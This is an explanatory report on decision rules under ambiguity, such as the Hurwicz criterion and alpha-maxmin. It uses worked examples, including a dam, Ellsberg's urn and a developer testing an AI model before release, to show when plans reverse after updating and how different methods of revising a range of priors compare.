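# Do decision rules that weigh the best and worst cases stay consistent as estimates of catastrophe change?

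## The decision rules and what it means to stay consistent

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule, maximising expected utility, is to choose the option with the highest average utility across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Other rules give separate weight to the worst case, or to both the worst and best cases. People use these rules when a decision carries a risk of catastrophe and the probabilities are in doubt. Such decisions are often made in stages. For example, a regulator licenses a trial, sees the results, then decides whether to license the full plant. Under a rule that weighs the best and worst cases, a plan that looked best at the first stage can look wrong at the second, even though the plan had allowed for the kind of evidence that arrived in between.

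### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to find this number, using the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4 if the traveller finds a trip there exactly as appealing as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

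The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a day at the beach that has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. Someone who follows the standard rule of maximizing expected utility goes to the beach if every alternative scores below 4.

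Probabilities move when evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose a house buyer puts the chance of subsidence at 10%. The surveyor gives a bad report on 80% of subsiding houses and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such houses, 100 are subsiding, and 80 of those get a bad report, as do 180 of the 900 sound ones. So 80 of the 260 houses with bad reports are subsiding, and a bad report raises the probability of subsidence from 10% to about 31%. A clean report lowers it to 20 in 740, a little under 3%.

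### Known probabilities and ambiguity

The buyer could start from a single figure because surveyors have seen a great many houses. In the encyclopedia's example, a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit is in a harder position. Even with good weather records for the region, she has to ask how far to trust them and whether they apply to that day. This doubt about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity. Ellsberg proposed the term in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) and tied it to the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information".

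Ellsberg imagined drawing a ball from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in an unknown proportion. For a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second, since yellow wins in both bets, implies the reverse. People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know (1/3 for red, 2/3 for black or yellow). Ellsberg reported that a number of reasonable people stood by their choices after seeing the conflict, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate.

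A set of priors can represent ambiguity by including every probability assignment the decision-maker treats as possible before new evidence. For the urn, the set contains every assignment that gives red a probability of 1/3, black any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the remaining probability.

### From the Hurwicz criterion to the α-maxmin rule

Ten years before Ellsberg's article, the economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a rule for a more extreme situation, in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities at all. It appeared in February 1951 in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research body, as the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts. The Hurwicz criterion is to score each option by

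H = α × (utility of its worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (utility of its best outcome)

and to choose the highest score. The chooser picks α, a number from 0 to 1.

Hurwicz also showed that a few mild-looking conditions force a rule to depend only on the best and worst outcomes. One condition is that it makes no difference which states of the world carry which payoffs. Another is that splitting one state into two with the same payoff changes nothing. A second post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, shows an awkward consequence of this result. If one option pays 0, 1 or 10 in three possible states and another pays 0, 9 or 10 in the same states, the second is never worse and sometimes much better, yet both get the same score for every α. The criterion also can't distinguish between the urn bets because, as Ellsberg pointed out, they all have the same worst outcome and the same best one.

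The way round the urn problem is to apply the formula to expected utilities. Work out an option's expected utility under every member of the set of priors, take the lowest and the highest, and compute

V = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

This is the α-maxmin rule, which *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) traces back to Hurwicz. If the $100 prize has utility 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 whatever α is. A bet on black is worth at least 0 and at most 2/3, so it scores (1 − α) × 2/3. "Red or yellow" scores 1 − 2α/3, and "black or yellow" scores 2/3. Any α above one half therefore ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", which matches both of the common choices.

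When α = 1, the rule depends only on the lowest expected utility and becomes the maximin rule, which the encyclopedia calls "arguably much too cautious" because it ignores the rest of the spread. The rule is called maximax when α = 0, since only the highest expected utility counts.

In this report, α is always the weight on the worst case, but sources differ. Buchak puts α on the best case, so her α of 0.25 is 0.75 here. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* puts α on the worst case in its prose but on the best case in the formula directly below. Readers can check any formula by setting α to 1, which leaves the minimum if α is the weight on the worst case and the maximum if it is the weight on the best.

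An invented case shows how much α can matter. The operator of an ageing dam can run it full, run it half full or drain it. Engineers estimate that the chance of failure over the next decade is between 2% and 10%. Running the dam full has utility 100 if it holds and −900 if it fails. Running it half full has utility 60 if it holds and −240 if it fails, and draining it has utility 38 either way. The expected utility of running full is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 80 at a 2% chance of failure and 0 at a 10% chance. The best score in each α column is in bold.

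| Option | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run full | 0 | 80 | **80** | **60** | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Run half full | 30 | 54 | 54 | 48 | **42** | 36 | 30 |
| Drain | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | **38** | **38** |

The choice moves from full to half full at an α of about 0.46, and from half full to drained at about 0.67. The original Hurwicz criterion, applied to outcomes alone, would have the operator drain the dam at any α above about 0.07. This threshold would be the same whether the chance of failure were 10% or one in a million, because the formula does not use probabilities.

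No option in this table gets better as failure becomes likelier, so the α-maxmin rule ranks the three exactly as expected utility would with a single failure probability of 2% + α × 8%. The two rules differ when options have their worst cases at opposite ends of the range. In the urn, for example, a bet on black does worst if there are no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" does worst if there are no yellow ones.

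α is also not a pure measure of caution. Frick and colleagues give an example in which one person has α = 3/4 and considers probabilities from 1/6 to 5/6 for an event, while another has α = 1 and considers only probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3. The two rank every bet on that event identically. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a committee "used an α of 0.75" unless they also know the range of probabilities it used.

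### Why catastrophe invites such rules

Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and where people's expectations diverge. Catastrophic risks tend to fit this description because the events are rare, which leaves little data, and experts who use different models reach different figures. Buchak notes that if three plausible climate models give three probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, scientists will generally report the interval or all three numbers rather than simply average them. Anyone who bases a decision on that report needs a rule that can handle a range of probabilities.

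People also point to the fact that the losses cannot be undone. I­rreversibility on its own seems a weaker reason, because expected utility can already register a permanent loss as a very low utility, as the −900 for the dam does. What some critics want is a refusal to trade at all. The encyclopedia explains that expected utility theory includes an axiom, continuity, under which no catastrophe is so bad that a small enough chance of it could not be worth running for some gain, and that some defenders of the precautionary principle drop this axiom. The α-maxmin rule does not go that far. Once the probabilities are known it coincides with expected utility, so its extra caution is a response to doubt about the odds. (Risk-weighted expected utility, by contrast, takes exact probabilities and gives extra weight to the worse outcomes.)

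### Plans, trees and reversals

A decision tree shows a staged decision as branching paths. Squares mark the points where the person chooses, and circles mark the points where something outside the person's control happens. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every square the person might reach.

Go back to the house buyer, and say that buying a sound house has utility 10, buying a subsiding one −40 and walking away 0. Leave the surveyor's fee aside. The tree has a circle for the survey, then one square after a clean report and another after a bad one. With two actions at each square there are four strategies:

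- Buy whatever the report: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.
- Buy only after a clean report: 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4.
- Buy only after a bad report: 0.18 × 10 − 0.08 × 40 = −1.4.
- Never buy: 0.

The best plan is to buy only after a clean report. If the report is bad, the chance of subsidence is about 31% and buying has an expected utility of roughly −5.4, so the buyer follows the plan and doesn't buy.

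This buyer satisfies both of the conditions used below, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency holds when a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when each foreseen situation arrives. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, describes it as agreement between preferences over contingent plans and preferences in the contingencies planned for. Consequentialism in decision trees, which is unrelated to the moral theory of that name, requires a choice at a later point to depend only on what can still happen from there. After the bad report, our buyer disregards the fee already paid and the clean report that might have come instead. A buyer who went ahead to avoid wasting the fee would violate consequentialism.

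Expected utility with Bayes' rule satisfies both conditions because each report contributes a separate term to the total. The 6.4 is the sum of 0.74 × 8.65 for the clean report and 0.26 × 0 for the bad one. The best action after a bad report is therefore also the one that the best overall plan contains at that square. The α-maxmin rule has no such split in general, and it can reverse itself. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) write in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* that allowing for ambiguity aversion in staged decisions usually means giving up one condition or the other.

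A reversal is a change of preference between two courses of action that breaks dynamic consistency. Most changes of mind are not reversals. Before the survey, the buyer preferred buying outright to walking away, by 5 to 0. After the bad report she prefers walking away, but this is not a reversal, because her plan was to walk away if the survey was bad. It would have been a reversal if she had made that plan, received the bad report, and then preferred to buy. The test compares the action she prefers now with the action her original plan assigned to this situation, not with what she would have done without any news.

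The plan must also have covered the situation. Hill describes an investor in a drug start-up that is running trials. An outsider might draw a tree in which the company announces either that the drug performs badly or that it does not. The investor may have thought the company could also announce nothing. In that case she was weighing different plans, and a mismatch on the outsider's tree does not show that she was inconsistent. Hill concludes that the right tree is the one the decision-maker had in mind. That seems right in principle, but it makes another party's decisions hard to audit, because a person who reverses a plan can always claim afterwards to have pictured a different tree. Listing the foreseen results in advance prevents most such claims.

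Choosers sometimes abandon a plan because their α or their utilities changed, which is not a fault of the rule. If new managers at the dam raise α from 0.25 to 0.75, the answer in the table changes from running full to draining, even though they have no news about the dam. An expected utility maximiser whose utilities shifted could abandon a plan in the same way. But the α-maxmin rule can produce a reversal even when the chooser keeps α and the utilities fixed and applies Bayes' rule correctly to every prior in the set.

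## Testing a rule for reversals on a decision tree

Anyone who can draw the tree for a decision can find out in advance whether a rule will reverse on it. The method is the same for every rule:

1. Draw the tree as the decision-maker sees it, with every result she foresees, and list the strategies.
2. Score every strategy at the start. Write down the action that the best one assigns to each later choice.
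3. Go to each later choice that the best strategy could lead to, and update the probabilities on the news that would have arrived by then.
4. Score the courses of action that remain open there, using the same α and the same utilities.
5. Compare the highest scorer with the action from step 2. If a different action now scores strictly higher, the rule reverses at that point.

Step 2 is harder when someone else made the decision, because the plan may exist only in that person's head. Her later behaviour doesn't reveal the plan, since we are testing whether she departed from it. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, suggests comparing what the person does in the real tree with what she does in a one-shot version, where the events come in the same order but she must fix all her actions before any uncertainty resolves. Her choice in the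 one-shot version shows which plan she thinks best. An auditor could get similar evidence by asking an organisation to file its full plan before the results come in.

### An invented case: train, test, release

A developer has trained an AI model and must decide whether to release it. She thinks the probability that the model is dangerous could be anything from 0 to 0.1, and she uses the α-maxmin rule with α = 1/2. Before deciding, she will see the result of a test that gives a warning for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Releasing a safe model has utility 30, releasing a dangerous one has utility −70, and shelving the model has utility 0. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates for real models.

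The test has two possible results, and two actions are available after each, so there are four strategies. For example, consider "shelve on a warning" at the top of the range, where the probability of danger is 0.1. The probability that the model is safe and passes the test is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that it is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The expected utility is therefore 0.81 × 30 − 0.01 × 70 = 23.6. The other entries are calculated the same way.

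| Strategy | Expected utility if danger has probability 0 | Expected utility if danger has probability 0.1 | Score at the start (α = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve on a warning | 27 | 23.6 | **25.3** |
| Release regardless | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Shelve regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release only on a warning | 3 | −3.6 | −0.3 |

So the developer plans to shelve the model if the test gives a warning and to release it otherwise.

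Suppose the warning comes. At the top of the range, 100 of every 1,000 such models are dangerous. Of these, 90 trigger a warning, and so do 90 of the 900 safe models, so half of the models with warnings are dangerous. At the bottom of the range no model is dangerous, so every warning is a false alarm and the probability stays at 0. The range after a warning therefore runs from 0 to 0.5. Releasing has an expected utility of 30 at the bottom of this range and −20 at the top, which gives a score of 5. Shelving still scores 0, so the developer now prefers to release the model she had planned to shelve.

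After a clean result, the range shrinks to between 0 and about 0.012 and releasing scores about 29.4, so she follows her plan. The rule reverses only after a warning, which is the result the test was meant to provide.

The reversal occurs because updating the midpoint of the range gives a different probability from updating the extremes and then averaging them. Releasing breaks even when the probability of danger is 0.3, since 0.7 × 30 equals 0.3 × 70. As with the dam, no option gets better as danger becomes more likely, so the rule works like expected utility with a single probability, which for α = 1/2 is the midpoint of the range. This midpoint is 0.05 at the start and 0.25 after the warning, but updating 0.05 by Bayes' rule gives about 0.32. Of 1,000 models, 50 would be dangerous and 45 of those would trigger a warning, along with 95 of the 950 safe ones, so 45 of the 140 models that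 trigger a warning would be dangerous. The updated midpoint is therefore above the break-even point, while the average of the updated extremes is below it.

The two figures differ because Bayes' rule stretches the range unevenly. After a warning, the lower half of the original range, from 0 to 0.05, becomes 0 to 0.32, and the upper half, from 0.05 to 0.1, becomes 0.32 to 0.5.

An expected utility maximiser who started at 0.05 would give the four strategies the same starting scores as the developer does. After a warning her probability would be 0.32 and releasing would score about −2.1, so she would shelve as planned. The maximin rule doesn't reverse here either. At the start it favours planning to shelve on a warning, by 23.6 to 20, and after the warning it still favours shelving, by 0 to −20.

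In between, the result depends on α. At the start, the developer prefers "shelve on a warning" to "release regardless" when α is above about 0.45. After the warning, she prefers shelving to releasing only when α is above 0.6. Between those two values, she plans to shelve on a warning but releases when it comes. Otherwise she follows her plan. A committee that is unsure of its α could run the test across the whole range it considers reasonable and check whether any values produce a reversal.

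### Reversals where there are no probabilities to update

The Hurwicz criterion can produce reversals even without updating. *Information Processing under Imprecise Risk with the Hurwicz criterion* (Jaffray and Jeleva, 2007) presents a small tree under complete ignorance, where the chooser rules out no probability assignment and so looks only at the best and worst outcomes. She can stay out and gain nothing. If she goes in, she gains nothing unless some event E occurs, in which case she chooses between a cautious option that pays 20 or 10 and a bold option that pays 25 or 0. With α = 1/2, she can rank plans by adding their best and worst payoffs.

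- At the start, going in and then choosing the cautious option scores 0 + 20 = 20. Going in and then choosing the bold option scores 0 + 25 = 25, and staying out scores 0.
- Once E has occurred, the cautious option scores 10 + 20 = 30 and the bold option scores 0 + 25 = 25.

She plans to be bold but prefers to be cautious once E occurs. At the start, both plans have a worst payoff of 0 because E might not occur, so the cautious option's guaranteed 10 adds nothing to its score. Once E occurs, that 0 is no longer possible, and the cautious option's worst payoff becomes 10. Jaffray and Jeleva also show that if going in paid 10 rather than 0 when E did not occur, the cautious plan would be best at the start. The reversal therefore comes from a payoff she can no longer receive when she makes the second choice.

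On this tree, the criterion reverses for every α between 1/3 and 1, a much wider range than on the developer's tree. This is because the bold plan scores higher at the start whenever α is below 1, but the cautious option scores higher after E whenever α is above 1/3.

*Sequential decision making under uncertainty* (Fargier and Guillaume, 2018) describes the opposite situation, in a tree with a weight of only 0.1 on the worst case. Both leading plans include a best payoff of 1 on another branch, so the last choice affects only the worst payoff, and "up" scores higher than "down", 0.904 to 0.9. When the chooser reaches that last choice, the payoff of 1 is no longer possible. The best cases now differ, and "down" scores higher, 0.864 to 0.684.

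In Fargier and Guillaume's analysis, the criterion lacks a property called weak monotonicity, which requires that if one set of possible payoffs scores at least as high as another, it still does so after the same extra payoffs are added to both. In Jaffray and Jeleva's tree, the payoffs 20 and 10 beat 25 and 0, but lose to them once a 0 is added to both sets. A rule based only on the worst payoff, or only on the best, satisfies weak monotonicity. Fargier and Guillaume prove that under any rule with this property, at least one of the plans ranked best at the start can be followed to the end without a change of mind. Someone using maximin in Jaffray and Jeleva's tree would at first find all the plans tied at 0. She could follow the cautious plan to the end, but if she broke the tie in favour of the bold plan, she would still change her mind later.

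Maximin is guaranteed to avoid reversals only when the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities. Choosers usually know something about them, and then maximin can lead to reversals too, as a multi-stage version of Ellsberg's urn shows.

### The sure-thing principle

Suppose two plans give the same result if some event does not occur. The sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms for expected utility, requires that the ranking of the plans not depend on what that shared result is. Savage argued, roughly, that if someone would not prefer the first plan knowing that the event had occurred, and would not prefer it knowing that the event had not, then she should not prefer it before finding out.

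The common choices in Ellsberg's urn violate the principle. Bets on red and on black give the same result if the ball is yellow, yet people prefer red when yellow loses and black when yellow also wins.

Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, puts this into a decision tree to show how the principle connects to reversals. Someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the chooser gets a win or a loss that was fixed in advance. If it isn't, she bets on red or on black. Suppose she satisfies both conditions from the previous section.

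- By consequentialism, when she hears "not yellow", her preference between red and black can't depend on what yellow would have paid.
- By dynamic consistency, her preference at the start between the plan to bet on red and the plan to bet on black matches her preference after she hears "not yellow".
- Her preference at the start therefore can't depend on what yellow pays either, which is the sure-thing principle.

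Anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices has to break one of the two conditions somewhere. Suppose a maximin chooser has the set of priors for the urn, the prize has utility 1, and yellow wins whether she bets on black or red. At the start, her lowest expected utility is 2/3 if she plans to bet on black and 1/3 if she plans to bet on red, so she plans to bet on black. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every member of the set, puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1. The lowest expected utility is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she switches to red.

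The same reversal happens for every α above one half. Choosers with α below one half don't reverse when yellow wins, but when it loses they plan to bet on black and then switch to red. Only an α of exactly one half avoids reversals in both versions of this tree, and it leads to reversals in both the developer's tree and Jaffray and Jeleva's.

The argument also assumes that the chooser judges a plan by the results it gives in each state of the world and does not care about the order in which she learns things. Theorists call this assumption reduction. When probabilities are known, it means treating a two-stage lottery as equal to the single lottery with the same overall odds.

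### Why only expected utility passes every test

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) turned this reasoning into a general theorem. Hammond considered trees that mix choices, chance events with known probabilities and states with unknown ones. He asked what follows if behaviour depends only on consequences and stays consistent in every part of every tree. Such behaviour must follow a preference ordering that satisfies a form of the sure-thing principle and its counterpart for known probabilities, the independence axiom. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion never changes their ranking. If the behaviour is also continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in probability don't cause jumps in preference, it maximises expected utility. As Etchart-Vincent restates the theorem in the terms used here, a chooser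 with complete, transitive and continuous preferences who accepts reduction and consequentialism is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies independence.

Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved explicitly that when all the probabilities are the chooser's own judgements, the paper's axioms yield both expected utility and Bayesian updating. The sure-thing principle helps explain why. It says that the ranking of two plans that differ only when E occurs never depends on the part they share, so that ranking can serve as the chooser's preference after E. For an expected utility maximiser, E has its own term in each plan's total, like each report in the house buyer's sum, and the shared part cancels out. The comparison then uses only the probabilities of the states in E, in their original proportions. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities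 as Bayes' rule.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, prove a compact version of the second half. Suppose someone maximises expected utility before and after each possible signal, and her utilities stay the same. Then she is dynamically consistent if and only if a single model of how the signals arise makes all her later probabilities the Bayesian updates of her earlier ones. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

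These theorems require the two conditions to hold for all events, so they don't imply that a chooser who departs from expected utility will reverse in a given tree. With α at 0.7, the developer doesn't reverse in her own decision, though she would with Ellsberg's urn. The theorems do imply that no value of α makes the rule safe in general, so she has to repeat the test whenever the tree, the payoffs or the range of probabilities changes. Siniscalchi describes violations of dynamic consistency as the norm rather than a pathology for choosers who depart from expected utility.

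### What a chooser can give up

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes the options as keeping two of three things: dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and the freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity. One can also keep part of each.

If the developer gives up dynamic consistency, she accepts that she will want to release the model after a warning, and she may take this into account when she plans. If she gives up consequentialism, she shelves the model because that was the plan, although releasing it now scores 5 and shelving it scores 0. She could also keep both conditions for a limited class of problems by using only rectangular sets of priors. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its one-step-ahead probabilities with its later conditional probabilities. In the extreme case, she could settle on a single probability, such as 0.05, and maximise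 expected utility.

Etchart-Vincent points out that one could drop reduction instead. The two-stage lottery would then count as different from the single lottery with the same odds, and the other conditions would no longer conflict. People often do treat the two lotteries differently in experiments. But dropping reduction makes any calculation with probabilities in a tree awkward, which may be why few theorists have pursued this option.

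One can also change the scoring formula. Fargier and Guillaume propose one for cases of complete ignorance. The chooser sets a threshold, then judges an option by its worst payoff if any payoff falls below the threshold, and by its best payoff otherwise. This rule uses both the best and worst payoffs and satisfies weak monotonicity, so a best plan always survives. But it makes no trade-offs between them. With a threshold of 5 in Jaffray and Jeleva's tree, every plan contains a payoff of 0, so all plans tie at the start and the rule doesn't help the chooser decide whether to go in.

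### Are reversals a sign of irrationality?

In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that none of this is worth its drawbacks, and that reversals are a reason to regard Ellsberg's choices as mistakes. They consider a person's choices irrational if she is embarrassed by them, wishing she had chosen differently, once someone explains what they imply without giving her any new information about the world. Most people react that way when they learn that they have rated an event as less likely than one of its own special cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices should react the same way once they see where those choices lead in a decision tree. An earlier version of their paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), works through the consequences, which depend on how the person handles the reversal.

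If she doesn't foresee the reversal, she can end up with an option that is worse in every state than another she could have had. Al-Najjar and Weinstein construct their example with the urn, but the same can happen to the developer. Suppose she plans to release the model whatever the test shows, and a consultant offers, for a fee of 0.2 units of utility, to make shelving automatic after a warning. She accepts, because 25.3 − 0.2 is more than 25. If the warning comes, the consultant offers to cancel the arrangement for a further fee of 1, and she accepts again, because releasing still scores 4 after the fee and shelving scores 0. She releases the model whatever the test shows, as she would have done without the consultant, but loses 0.2 if there is no warning and 1.2 if there is. Siniscalchi agrees that this behaviour isn't rational.

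A chooser who foresees the reversal may turn down free information. In the version of the urn where yellow wins, a maximin chooser would rather bet now than first hear whether the ball is yellow, because after hearing "not yellow" she would bet on what she now considers the wrong colour. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the available data.

Siniscalchi answers that the two options differ in more than information, because only betting now lets the bettor commit to black. She may therefore prefer to bet now without disliking information, just as someone may prefer an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 2 without enjoying risk, since the gamble has a higher average payoff. If she could commit to any plan in advance, information could never make her worse off, because she could plan to ignore it.

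This seems to describe correctly what she is doing, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein deny that she has a good reason to want the commitment. A smoker who flushes away cigarettes is guarding against an urge that thinking won't remove, while the ambiguity-averse chooser is guarding against her own method of reasoning about the odds, which she could change. Siniscalchi sees no useful distinction between the two cases. In his view, the chooser's preferences are what matter, and if she disliked what a formula recommended, she would already have stopped using it.

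The remaining possibility is that she sticks to her plan, but she may then appear to be swayed by money already spent, which economics students are taught to avoid. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and yellow loses, but a maximin chooser can pay a fee at the start to make yellow win as well. At a fee of 3, her best plan is to pay and then bet on black, which guarantees an expected 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. Without paying, she can guarantee at most an expected 3.33, by betting on red. At a fee of 4, paying and betting on black guarantees an expected value of only 2.67, so she bets on red without paying. When she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she therefore bets on black if the fee was 3 and on red if it was 4, although the information and the remaining gains are the same.

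Siniscalchi replies that the fee only determines which plan was best, and that someone who has deliberately given up consequentialism should expect her choice to depend on the rest of the tree. But Siniscalchi shares some of the unease. In some pairs of trees, a chooser receives identical news, yet keeping to the plan requires her to treat the odds as ambiguous in one and known in the other, just because a branch that has already closed would have paid a different amount. This fits badly with Ellsberg's idea that ambiguity comes from the quality of one's information.

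The two sides also disagree about why people make Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people have a habit of being wary of bets, which makes sense in ordinary life because whoever offers a bet may be able to influence the odds, and that they misapply this habit to an urn that nobody can tamper with. Siniscalchi doubts that this can explain a pattern that experimenters have found across countries and age groups, including in some experiments designed to rule out such suspicion.

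Siniscalchi accepts the embarrassment test but asks that people be allowed to reconsider their preferences for as long as they like before anyone calls their reversals irrational. If they still reverse, Siniscalchi argues, a critic who calls them irrational is expressing a taste for dynamic consistency and has not found an error. The people in Ellsberg's report who stood by their choices give this reply some support, although they had considered only single choices and not what would follow from them in a decision tree.

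The reply holds only for people who have done this reconsidering, and an organisation that adopts the α-maxmin rule as a formula usually hasn't. The developer picked α = 1/2 before she knew that it would mean releasing a model after a warning. If she finds that unacceptable, Siniscalchi's own advice would be to drop the formula.

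## Revising the range of risk estimates when evidence arrives

The developer and the maximin bettor both reversed their plans after updating every prior in their sets. Other methods of revising a set of priors exist, and the choice of method can determine whether a decision maker keeps the original plan after seeing the evidence. The plain Hurwicz criterion scores only outcomes, so it has no probabilities to revise.

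### Evidence under the plain Hurwicz criterion

Suppose the developer applies the original criterion with α = 1/2. The worst outcome of releasing is −70 and the best is 30, so releasing scores −20, while shelving scores 0. Because the test misses 10% of dangerous models, both outcomes remain possible after one clean result or a thousand, and releasing still scores −20.

The score changes only when evidence rules out an outcome or changes how good or bad an outcome would be. A proof that the model is safe would raise the score of releasing from −20 to 30. A safeguard that limited the worst loss to −20 would raise the score to 5, and she would release. But a test that can give both false positives and false negatives rules out neither outcome, so it can't change her decision, whatever her α.

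Changing the weights doesn't help. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains that some of the rules Hurwicz characterised have weights that vary with the gap between the best and worst utilities, but that no rule in the class can take account of a catastrophe becoming less likely. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) intended their account for complete ignorance, and someone who knows a test's error rates is not completely ignorant. Since most safety evidence makes a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible, the plain criterion seems a poor choice for almost any decision that includes a testing stage.

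### Prior-by-prior updating

With a set of priors, evidence can count even when it rules nothing out. Prior-by-prior updating, which many papers call full Bayesian updating, has three steps:

1. For each prior P in the set, find P(E), the probability it gave to the evidence E. Every prior must give E some chance.
2. Replace P by its Bayesian update, under which any event F has probability P(F and E) ÷ P(E).
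3. Collect the updated priors and apply the α-maxmin rule to the new set.

Updating a range of probabilities of danger only requires updating its two ends, because a higher prior always leads to a higher updated probability. This is how the developer's range went from 0–0.1 to 0–0.5 after a warning.

The method discards nothing, and the order in which the evidence arrives makes no difference. If one person's set contains another's at the start, it still does afterwards. *Learning under ambiguity* (Ngangoue, 2021) found that 54% of subjects in an experiment on asset prices behaved in line with the method.

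Its weakness is that it never removes a prior from the set, however badly that prior predicted the evidence. The lowest prior in the developer's range gives danger zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't change that. If she ran the test repeatedly, with independent errors, and got a warning every time, her range would approach 0–1. The score of releasing would then approach 30 − 100α, the score under the plain Hurwicz criterion. A developer with α = 0.25 would release the model however many warnings she got.

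This failure is easy to prevent by starting the range just above 0. If the bottom had started at 0.001, three warnings in a row would have raised it to about 0.42. That is above the break-even probability of 0.3, so she would shelve the model whatever her α. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, recommends more generally that the initial set exclude any prior that assigns a probability of 0 or 1.

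A range that excludes certainty still keeps estimates that predict badly for a long time. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) imagines a woman saving for retirement who consults three experts on whether the economy will grow, stay flat or shrink. News of rising unemployment then rules out growth.

| Expert | Grow | Flat | Shrink | Probability given to the news | Updated probability of "shrink" |
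|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| Second | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| Third | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 11/12 | 7/11 |

Under prior-by-prior updating, the decision maker keeps taking the first expert as seriously as the third, even though the first thought the news probably wouldn't arrive. Kovach thinks she might reasonably lose confidence in the first expert.

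### Maximum-likelihood updating

In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) proposed maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors in the set that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. They linked the rule to classical statistics, where researchers often choose the hypothesis that makes the data most probable.

In the developer's case, a model with prior probability p of being dangerous triggers a warning with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. This is 0.10 at the bottom of her range and 0.18 at the top, where p = 0.1. After a warning, she keeps only the prior that made the warning most likely, 0.1, which updates to 0.5. Releasing the model now scores −20, so she shelves it as planned.

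She avoids a reversal only because of her value of α. With only one prior left, α no longer affects the score, so every developer with this range shelves after a warning. Those with α below about 0.45 had planned to release even after a warning, so they now reverse. Prior-by-prior updating produced reversals for α between 0.45 and 0.6, so the change of method only changes which developers reverse.

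Ellsberg's urn shows the same thing. When a maximin bettor hears "not yellow", maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior that made this news most likely. That prior has 60 black balls and no yellow ones, so black is twice as likely as red and she bets on black. If yellow would have won, this is the bet she had planned, whereas prior-by-prior updating made her switch to red. If yellow would have lost, she had planned to bet on red, so maximum likelihood updating makes her switch and prior-by-prior updating does not.

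*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng 2021) reports an interpretation by Gilboa and Schmeidler that helps to explain the pattern. On this interpretation, the chooser evaluates her options as if she would have received the best possible outcome had the evidence been different, and is disappointed that it wasn't. Her choices then tend to fit her plan when different evidence really would have led to a good outcome, as it would when yellow wins.

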